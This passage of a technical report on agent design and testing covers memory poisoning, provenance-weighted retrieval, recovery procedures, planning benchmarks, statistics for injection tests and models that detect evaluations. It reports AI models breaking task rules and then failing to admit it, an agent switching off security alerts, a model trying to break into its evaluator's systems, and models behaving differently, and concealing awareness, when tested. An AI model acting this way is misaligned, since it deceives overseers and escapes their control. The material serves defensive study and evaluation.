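Plain false statements can get past a check completely. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) added 360 short, false conversations to an assistant's memory, such as one saying that the user had 15 playlists instead of 20. These conversations were only 1.2% of the memory but cut the assistant's accuracy from 85% to 30%. The screening software, which caught 83% of indirect prompt injections in a separate test, didn't reject any of them because it looked for suspicious content, and a wrong number isn't suspicious. A reviewer who compared each new statement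 with existing entries might have done better, because the correct facts were already in the memory.

Reviewing the stored lessons does not prevent the effect that Zhao and colleagues found, because each lesson was harmless on its own. Retrieving fewer lessons per task would help, but the agent would gain somewhat less from them.

### Recording where each entry came from

If the software records each entry's source, it can favour trusted sources when it retrieves entries. Karunanidhi tested a common way of doing this, in which trust adds to an entry's score. Leaving out some smaller terms, the score of entry $m$ for a question $q$ is

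$$\mathrm{score}(m)=w_s\,\mathrm{sim}(q,m)+w_t\,\tau(m),$$

where $\mathrm{sim}$ measures similarity to the question and $\tau$ is 0.7 for the user's own conversations and 0 for untrusted sources. A trusted entry stays ahead only while the attacker's advantage in similarity is less than $0.7\,w_t/w_s$.

With the product's default weights ($w_t=0.15$, $w_s=0.60$), that limit is 0.175. The false entries copied the wording of the questions and gained 0.32, so the defence did almost nothing, and accuracy was 31.7%. Raising $w_t$ to 0.35 and lowering $w_s$ to 0.45 raised the limit to 0.544 and accuracy to 47.5%. But this setting effectively excluded everything from untrusted sources. When Karunanidhi labelled the genuine answers as untrusted and planted no false entries, accuracy fell from 85.8% to 4.2%.

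That would be a serious problem for the catering assistant, because the correct notice period comes from a document that an outsider helped write. Karunanidhi suggests limiting how much of the retrieved text may come from untrusted sources instead of lowering its score, but hasn't tested this. Another option is to store an outsider's statement as a claim, so that an entry reads "the caterer's contract gives 60 days" instead of "the notice period is 60 days". In *Ground Truth First* (2026), a memory that kept this distinction led to no false assertions in 42 trials, an encouraging result from a small test.

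The source record also has to be kept when an agent rewrites an entry. *MemLineage* (2026) describes an agent that summarises a supplier's document and saves the summary under the user's name. In the next session, the agent sees only the summary, which appears to come from the user. MemLineage prevents this by making every derived entry keep the untrusted label of its source. But as with source records for documents, a perfect label can't show that an entry is true. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) notes that a hijacked plug-in with write permission can put a valid cryptographic signature on false entries.

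### Expiry, deletion and earlier versions

Expiry dates would limit how long a bad entry can affect the agent, but there is little direct evidence for them. Gao and colleagues leave time-based memory decay to future work. The fading that Yang and colleagues observed supports expiry only indirectly, since newer entries may have crowded out the planted one. Expiry would also have to cover entries derived from earlier ones, or an agent could renew a bad lesson each time it used it. Expiry also removes good lessons, such as one about the catering contract that the assistant learns this November and may not need again until next November.

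Deleting bad entries works well when somebody knows which ones they are. When Gao and colleagues removed the planted entries, between 89% and 96% of the corrupted responses became correct, depending on the type of attack. Finding every affected entry is harder. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) observes that selective recovery becomes difficult once an agent has rewritten an experience or built other entries on it.

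*memorywire* (2026) compares seven recovery procedures on a memory with 30 hostile entries. Its score combines the share of hostile entries removed ($E$), the share of useful memory kept ($U$) and resistance to the hostile content coming back ($R$):

$$\frac{2EU}{E+U}\times R.$$

Doing nothing and deleting everything both score zero. Deleting all entries from untrusted sources scored highest, at 0.64. No automatic procedure could handle a hostile instruction inside an otherwise true entry from a trusted source, because deleting the entry also removes the true part. The accompanying tool sets such entries aside for human review.

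Restoring a saved copy of the whole memory avoids tracing every derived entry, but the company loses whatever the agent has learned since that copy and has to know roughly when the problem began. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) therefore favours recording each entry's source, version and time when the software writes it, which makes later audits and rollbacks possible.

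### Testing again after updates

Regular safety tests can show which saved copy to restore. Shao and colleagues tested their service agent every ten rounds, so they could trace its collapse to between rounds 50 and 60. A company with the same records could have restored the copy from round 50. Zhao and colleagues also found the decline, and when it began, by repeating safety tests every 10 or 20 steps. Neither study measured how much harm regular testing would prevent in actual use.

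The tests have to include requests that the agent should refuse, because the memories that weakened refusals came from ordinary successful work. Some tests should also plant hostile text in one session and check for its effects several sessions later. Running all these tests after every new lesson would be impractical, so the developer can queue new lessons, add them in batches, and let the agent use each batch only after the updated memory has passed.

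## Choosing a design and testing the choice

Most experiments so far compared one design with a baseline, on tasks the researchers picked to suit that design. Testing several designs on the same tasks with the same models is more useful. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues did this in October 2026 with 50 tasks written in plain language, such as stacking blocks, delivering parcels and moving hospital patients between wards. Software checked every action against a formal model of the task, which was hidden from the agent. Ten of the tasks had no solution.

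Four models attempted the tasks in two ways, for 1,800 runs in total. In the planning runs, the model wrote a complete plan without acting, using one of six prompting methods. In the acting runs, it worked step by step as an agent, and an impossible action ended the run. The three kinds of agent were a plain ReAct loop, a loop in which the model wrote itself lessons after malformed calls (adapted from Reflexion), and a loop in which a second call to the same model critiqued each action. The table shows the share of the 40 solvable tasks that each setup solved.

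| Model | Planning, simplest prompt | Planning, best prompt | ReAct | With lessons | With critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.5% | 77.5% | 40.0% | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 45.0% | 65.0% | 32.5% | 27.5% | 32.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 25.0% | 25.0% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.5% | 27.5% | 7.5% | 7.5% | 0.0% |

Every model did worse when it acted, and neither the lessons nor the critic beat plain ReAct with any model. But the test put both additions at a disadvantage. Reflexion normally learns by retrying a failed task, which the rules didn't allow, and the critic couldn't look at the current state. Each action the critic rejected also used up one of the run's limited calls, so 15% of its runs on solvable tasks ran out of calls, compared with 0.6% for ReAct.

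### Why acting should have done at least as well

An agent in this test could always have copied the planner. It could make enough inspecting calls to learn the whole task, write a plan, carry out the steps and submit the result. With $c$ inspecting calls and a plan $\pi$ of $|\pi|$ actions, this works whenever

$$c+|\pi|+1\le K,$$

where $K$ is the limit on calls. Four inspecting calls were enough here, and $K$ was three times the length of the shortest plan, with a minimum of 20. The longest solvable task needed 63 actions, so copying the planner would have taken 68 of the 189 available calls. Nothing in the environment happened by chance, so any plan that was valid on paper would also have worked in practice.

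The agents' lower scores therefore came from how they worked rather than from the environment. They checked the current state before only 7.3% of their actions, and in 58% of the runs where an agent acted, it never checked. The lack of checking can't fully explain the gap, because the planners never checked either. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues think a more likely cause is that the agents committed to one action at a time before they had a complete plan. The three designs didn't include an agent that had to collect the facts, write a full plan and then execute it, which would have tested this explanation.

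The argument holds only if a fixed set of inspecting calls reveals the whole task. In the catering task, the assistant can't know which files to open until it has searched, so it can't copy a planner exactly. It can still finish all its inspecting before it sends anything, and a builder can enforce that order in code.

The model affected success more than the kind of agent did. Average success in the acting runs ranged from 5% to 37% across models, but only from 19% to 23% across the three kinds of agent. Design can matter much more when the agent divides the work or retries, as with the hierarchies and searches that Oota and colleagues tested on ALFWorld.

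### Newer models plan much better

All four models are old. The GPT-4o versions date from 2024, the Gemini 2.0 models belong to the same generation, and none was trained for long reasoning. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues chose such models because ReAct and the other methods were originally designed for them.

On planning alone, models have improved greatly since then. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, gave models 360 new tasks, including stacking puzzles with up to 477 blocks, and checked every plan with software. GPT-4.1 solved 20 tasks, GPT-5 solved 205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. The best specialised planning program solved 234. When random strings replaced all the meaningful names, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231, so it wasn't relying much on familiar words. The specialised programs often need only seconds on one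 processor core, so they still use less computing power for a task that somebody can write out formally.

Extra structure around a model now helps some models but not others. *PlanBench* is an older collection of planning tasks, and *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) used it to test an agent system built on PDDL, a formal language for describing planning tasks. The system raised GPT-5-mini's average from 76.6% to 91.6% and also helped GPT-5.4 substantially. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97% with or without it. Builders should therefore test each new model without the extra structure, since a component that was worthwhile last year may now add nothing.

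Neither study had the models act, so neither shows whether the gap between planning and acting has closed.

### What developers report

Kapoor and colleagues argued in *AI Agents That Matter* (2025) that evaluations should report cost alongside accuracy, because simple baselines often beat complex agents once cost counts. In the 1,800 runs, planning cost less than a quarter as much as acting, averaging $0.007 per run against $0.031, and succeeded more often. Dividing each cost by the average success rate gives roughly $0.15 per solved task for acting and $0.02 for planning, about an eightfold difference.

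The cost of a mistake can matter far more than the cost of tokens. If an unwanted renewal of the catering contract costs the company $20,000, making that renewal one percentage point less likely is worth $200, while the 20-call loop in the earlier example cost at most $0.54 in input. For a help desk that handles a million simple questions a month, where a wrong answer costs little, the price per run could determine which design is best. Arunkumar and colleagues list five measures for comparing agents: cost, latency, accuracy, security and stability.

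In *Building effective agents*, Anthropic advised developers to start with the simplest solution and add complexity only when it helps. It considered a single model call with retrieval and a few examples enough for many applications. In June 2025, it described a case where complexity helped, a research system in which a lead agent sends several workers to search in parallel. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as the workers, the system outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's own research test.

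That system also used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, compared with about four times for a single agent, so some of the gain probably came from doing more work. Anthropic thought the arrangement was poorly suited to tasks whose parts depend closely on one another, and that most coding has less work that agents can do in parallel than research does. The models are old, but the reasoning about dependence still applies. For example, two workers can look up two caterers at once, but neither can write the cancellation until somebody has established which contract is in force.

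More recent accounts focus on controlling capable agents. OpenAI wrote in July 2026 that it had paused internal use of a long-running model after several incidents. It then rebuilt its safeguards in layers, including monitoring of whole trajectories. Its engineers turned the failures into tests and found that better results on those tests led to safer behaviour in use. A company with a much simpler assistant can do the same by adding a test case each time a manager corrects the assistant.

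### Five questions for choosing a design

1. Is an answer from documents enough? If so, give the system no tools that change anything. Start with a fixed retrieval pipeline, and let the model direct the search only if a single search fails on realistic questions.
2. Does somebody know the steps in advance? If so, write them in code and use the model for the parts that require reading or writing. If the steps depend on what the agent finds, use a loop for that part of the task.
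3. Can somebody undo every action? If not, put a check in code, a person's approval, or both, directly before each action that nobody can undo.
4. Can outsiders write text that the model reads? If so, arrange the system so that this text can't choose a consequential action. A fixed plan does this, and a system like CaMeL also tracks where the data came from. If the task won't fit a fixed plan, take away the agent's access to private data or its means of sending anything out.
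5. Does the task recur, with a reliable sign of success? Add experience memory only if both are true, and only if the company is willing to keep retesting the agent.

Somebody should answer these questions for each part of a task, because one product can need several designs.

For the catering contract, the manager wants an email sent as well as an answer. Most of the steps are known in advance: find the contracts, determine which is in force, calculate the deadline, compare it with today's date, and decide whether to send the email. Only the search for the contract in force is unpredictable. A loop can do that part with tools that can only inspect files, and return the contract's file name and notice period in a fixed format. Ordinary code does the rest. It calculates the deadline, takes the address from the supplier records and fills in a standard letter.

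The email cannot be unsent, so the manager approves it first, after seeing the contract's file name, its status in the company's records and the calculated deadline. The manager should get the same information when the code decides to send nothing, because a forged notice period could stop the email without triggering an approval request. The task recurs with every supplier, but the assistant should not write its own lessons, because it cannot reliably tell whether a run succeeded. A run based on a superseded contract looks fine. A person can add the instruction to check the records.

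Open-ended research needs a different design. Suppose the manager asks which local caterers could replace the current one and what their customers think of them. The task only requires an answer, but nobody can list the searches in advance, so model-directed retrieval suits it. If the budget allows, several workers can each investigate one caterer. The workers read web pages that anyone can write, and fetching a web address can send data out, so they should have no access to the company's contracts. The agent should also have a limit on searches, because Onweller and colleagues found that citations became less accurate as searches increased. It is hard to judge whether such a report is complete, so the agent has no good signal for automatic learning.

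Repairing software gives the agent the most freedom. The agent can't know the steps before it finds the fault, but it can work in a copy of the project, where mistakes are easy to discard. It can also try several fixes in separate copies and run the project's tests on each. A loop or a hierarchy fits well, with a person reviewing the fix before it is added to the real project. The copy should contain no working passwords, because bug reports and outside code can carry hostile instructions. Memory is more promising here than in the other two tasks, because faults recur and tests give a fairly good signal if the agent can't edit them.

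### The risks of each design

The table applies the report's three questions about untrusted text to the main designs. Experience memory has its own row because it adds to the risks of whichever design uses it.

| Design | Who can write text the model reads? | What can that text change? | How long does the effect last? | Cost | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed retrieval pipeline | Anyone who can add to the collection | The answer, including any links in it | Until somebody checks the answer and removes the document | One search and one model call | The cited passage is missing, out of date or on another point |
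| Model-directed retrieval | The same people, and the owners of any site it searches | The answer and the later searches | As above | Several searches and model calls | The agent repeats a search, or stops at the first of several conflicting documents |
| Reason-and-act loop | Anyone whose text a tool returns | The next call and its arguments | Until the run ends, but a sent email is permanent | Each call includes the whole history again, which caching makes cheaper | The log contains a call nobody requested, or lacks one the agent reported |
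| Fixed plan, enforced by software | The same people, but only after the planner has finished | Values passed between steps, and which branch runs | As in a loop | As few as two model calls, but far more tokens with CaMeL | A step returns the wrong kind of result, or the run ends without acting |
| Experience memory | Also anyone whose text reached an earlier run | Later runs, including unrelated ones | Until somebody deletes the entry and everything derived from it | Extra tokens on every call, and regular retesting | The agent behaves differently although the model and the task are the same |

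Several of these signs appear only in the log of tool calls or the list of retrieved passages, so a buyer should ask whether a product keeps these records and lets customers export them.

### Five tests

A success rate shows how often the agent reached the goal, but not whether it got there acceptably or how close the failures came. In the planning runs with the simplest prompt, 45% of Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's plans had no impossible steps, but only 25% also reached the goal. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues therefore recommend reporting valid steps, types of failure and recognition of impossible tasks along with success.

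To check trajectories, a developer writes rules that ordinary code can apply to the log. For the catering assistant, they might be:

- The run opened every contract with this caterer before calculating the deadline.
- It got today's date before any email went out.
- It sent at most one email, to the address in the supplier records, with no attachments.
- Its final report agrees with the email log.

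The same code can often block a bad call before it takes effect. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues recommend this over letting the model decide when to check. Asking the agent afterwards is much less reliable. UK AISI tested five leading models in 475 runs each, and all five broke the rules of a task. When asked about it, the models described what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026).

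Rules that check each call separately can miss harm that comes from a combination of calls or from an odd reading of an instruction. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that a user at OpenAI told an agent not to send Slack messages. The agent took this to include monitoring notifications and switched off security alerts. A developer should therefore also check the state of the system after each run, including the parts that should not have changed.

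Impossible tasks test whether an agent will stop. In the 1,800-run comparison, models recognised that a task was impossible in only 32 of 360 attempts, and they wrongly gave up once in 1,440 attempts at solvable tasks. A test with only solvable tasks would not have shown how often models fail to recognise impossible ones. The easiest way to make an impossible task is to change one detail of a solvable one. For the catering assistant, a developer could remove the contract from the files, or delete the dates and status from both versions. The assistant should then tell the manager what is missing.

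These tests should run in a secure environment. UK AISI once gave a model a cybersecurity task that a configuration error had made impossible. The model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into UK AISI's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert.

A developer can plant documents to test whether the agent notices false or outdated text, asking the same question with only the current contract, with only the superseded one, with both, and with a forged amendment. Korn's results suggest that hedged answers should be counted separately from wrong ones. The developer should also count how often the agent opened the right document, because it can reach the right answer by luck.

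To test how an agent handles injected instructions, the developer places hostile text everywhere an outsider could put it, including in documents the agent opens late in a run. The developer should separately count runs that end before the agent reaches the text, as in Rashidi's experiment. The test should also measure completed tasks, and the attacker, whether a person or a model, should be able to revise the text after each failed attack.

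If the agent has experience memory, the developer should repeat all these tests after each batch of new entries, using the same tasks and number of runs, and add the refusal tests made necessary by Zhao and colleagues' findings.

### What a small test can prove

Suppose a developer makes 20 attempts to inject an instruction and none succeeds. If the true success rate were 5%, the chance of this result would be $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%, so a clean test of this size is weak evidence. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard way to calculate the range of plausible rates, has this upper limit when none of $n$ attempts succeeds:

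$$\frac{z^2}{n+z^2},\qquad z=1.96.$$

A slightly more lenient method solves $(1-p)^n=0.05$ for $p$, the rate at which a clean result would have a 5% probability. The solution is about $3/n$.

| Attempts, none successful | Upper limit, Wilson | Upper limit, lenient method |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16% | 14% |
| 50 | 7.1% | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.7% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.4% | 0.3% |

If 20 attempted attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be about 16%. After 300 failures, it could still be about 1%. Whether 1% is acceptable depends on the action and on how often the agent will face an attack.

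Both methods assume that the attempts are independent and resemble those the agent will face later. If the 300 attempts are 20 repeats of each of 15 scenarios, the developer has learned a lot about those scenarios but has sampled only 15. The Wilson limit on the share of new scenarios in which the agent would be vulnerable is about 20%. Adding scenarios is usually more useful than repeating the same ones.

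A measured attack success rate also depends on what counts as one attempt. Gemini 4 Argon's 2.3% in Gray Swan's injection test, for example, is the chance that at least one of 15 attacks succeeds. If those attacks were independent, each would succeed only about 0.16% of the time. A developer who made 300 single attempts would have a 63% chance of seeing none succeed, and might wrongly conclude that the model was immune.

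When comparing two designs on the same tasks, only the tasks where their results differ count as evidence. If the designs were equally good, each of those tasks would be equally likely to favour either one. The probability that $m$ such tasks all favour the same design is

$$2\times\left(\tfrac12\right)^m.$$

This probability is 6.3% for five tasks and 3.1% for six. If five tasks that worked before a memory update now fail, and none has improved, the result just misses the usual 5% threshold. That threshold is a convention for making claims, so a company would be wise to investigate five new failures anyway.

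Testing many designs at once calls for stronger evidence, because one of them may look good by chance. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues made 20 comparisons in the planning runs, so the most significant result needed a p-value below 0.05/20, or 0.25%. Reaching that takes at least ten tasks that all favour one design, a difference of 25 percentage points on a set of 40. GPT-4o gained 20 points when its prompt asked it to reason step by step first, which was too little to meet the threshold, though the gain may still be real. If a supplier claims a five-point improvement on 40 tasks, the difference is only two tasks.

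### Models that suspect a test

Larger samples don't help if the agent behaves differently in tests than in real use, and recent models often detect that they may be in a test. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, based on pre-release tests of models.

The effect on results can go either way. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied six models at OpenAI, comparing a test of whether agents respect warnings with similar situations in anonymised records of real coding work. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. According to Infobae, the models voiced suspicion of being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

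Suspicion alone didn't seem to cause the difference. When Hsu and Arnesen told agents that they were in an evaluation, performance didn't change significantly. Naming the right objective improved it substantially, and naming a wrong one lowered it. Agents that correctly guessed the test was about respecting warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time. Those that thought it was about resisting prompt injection succeeded 22.8% of the time, possibly because they took the genuine warnings for attacks. Hsu and Arnesen caution that the match between test and real cases is approximate. In a test, the catering assistant could likewise take a genuine clause about where to send notices for an attack and ignore it.

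A small experiment with a newer model found a large effect in the other direction. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a task with a tempting shortcut and added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while for Fable 5.1 it barely changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative. The added line also hints at what the test measures, so the result is compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's finding that a test's supposed objective matters more than the fact that it is a test.

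Reading an agent's reasoning won't reliably reveal whether it suspects a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that in tests by the UK institute, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but mentioned this in only 2.3% of interactions. Anthropic also examines its models' internals for signs of such awareness. For Claude Mythos 5.2, this analysis linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic reports little about whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe than it is.

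Realistic tests reduce the problem, but they need regular updating. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) warns that a setting that seems real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Even a simulation built from real conversations can be recognizable as a simulation if the simulated tools return inconsistent results. An office assistant's test files should therefore be copies of real ones, with the usual clutter, and the tools should be the real tools wherever that is safe.

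A company can also test on live work. For the first few weeks, the assistant handles real requests while the harness holds every outgoing email for a manager, who sends it, corrects it or discards it. The developer checks these runs against the same trajectory rules as the tests and compares the two failure rates. If the assistant opens the current contract in 95% of tests but only 70% of real requests, 70% is the better estimate of how often it will do so on future requests.
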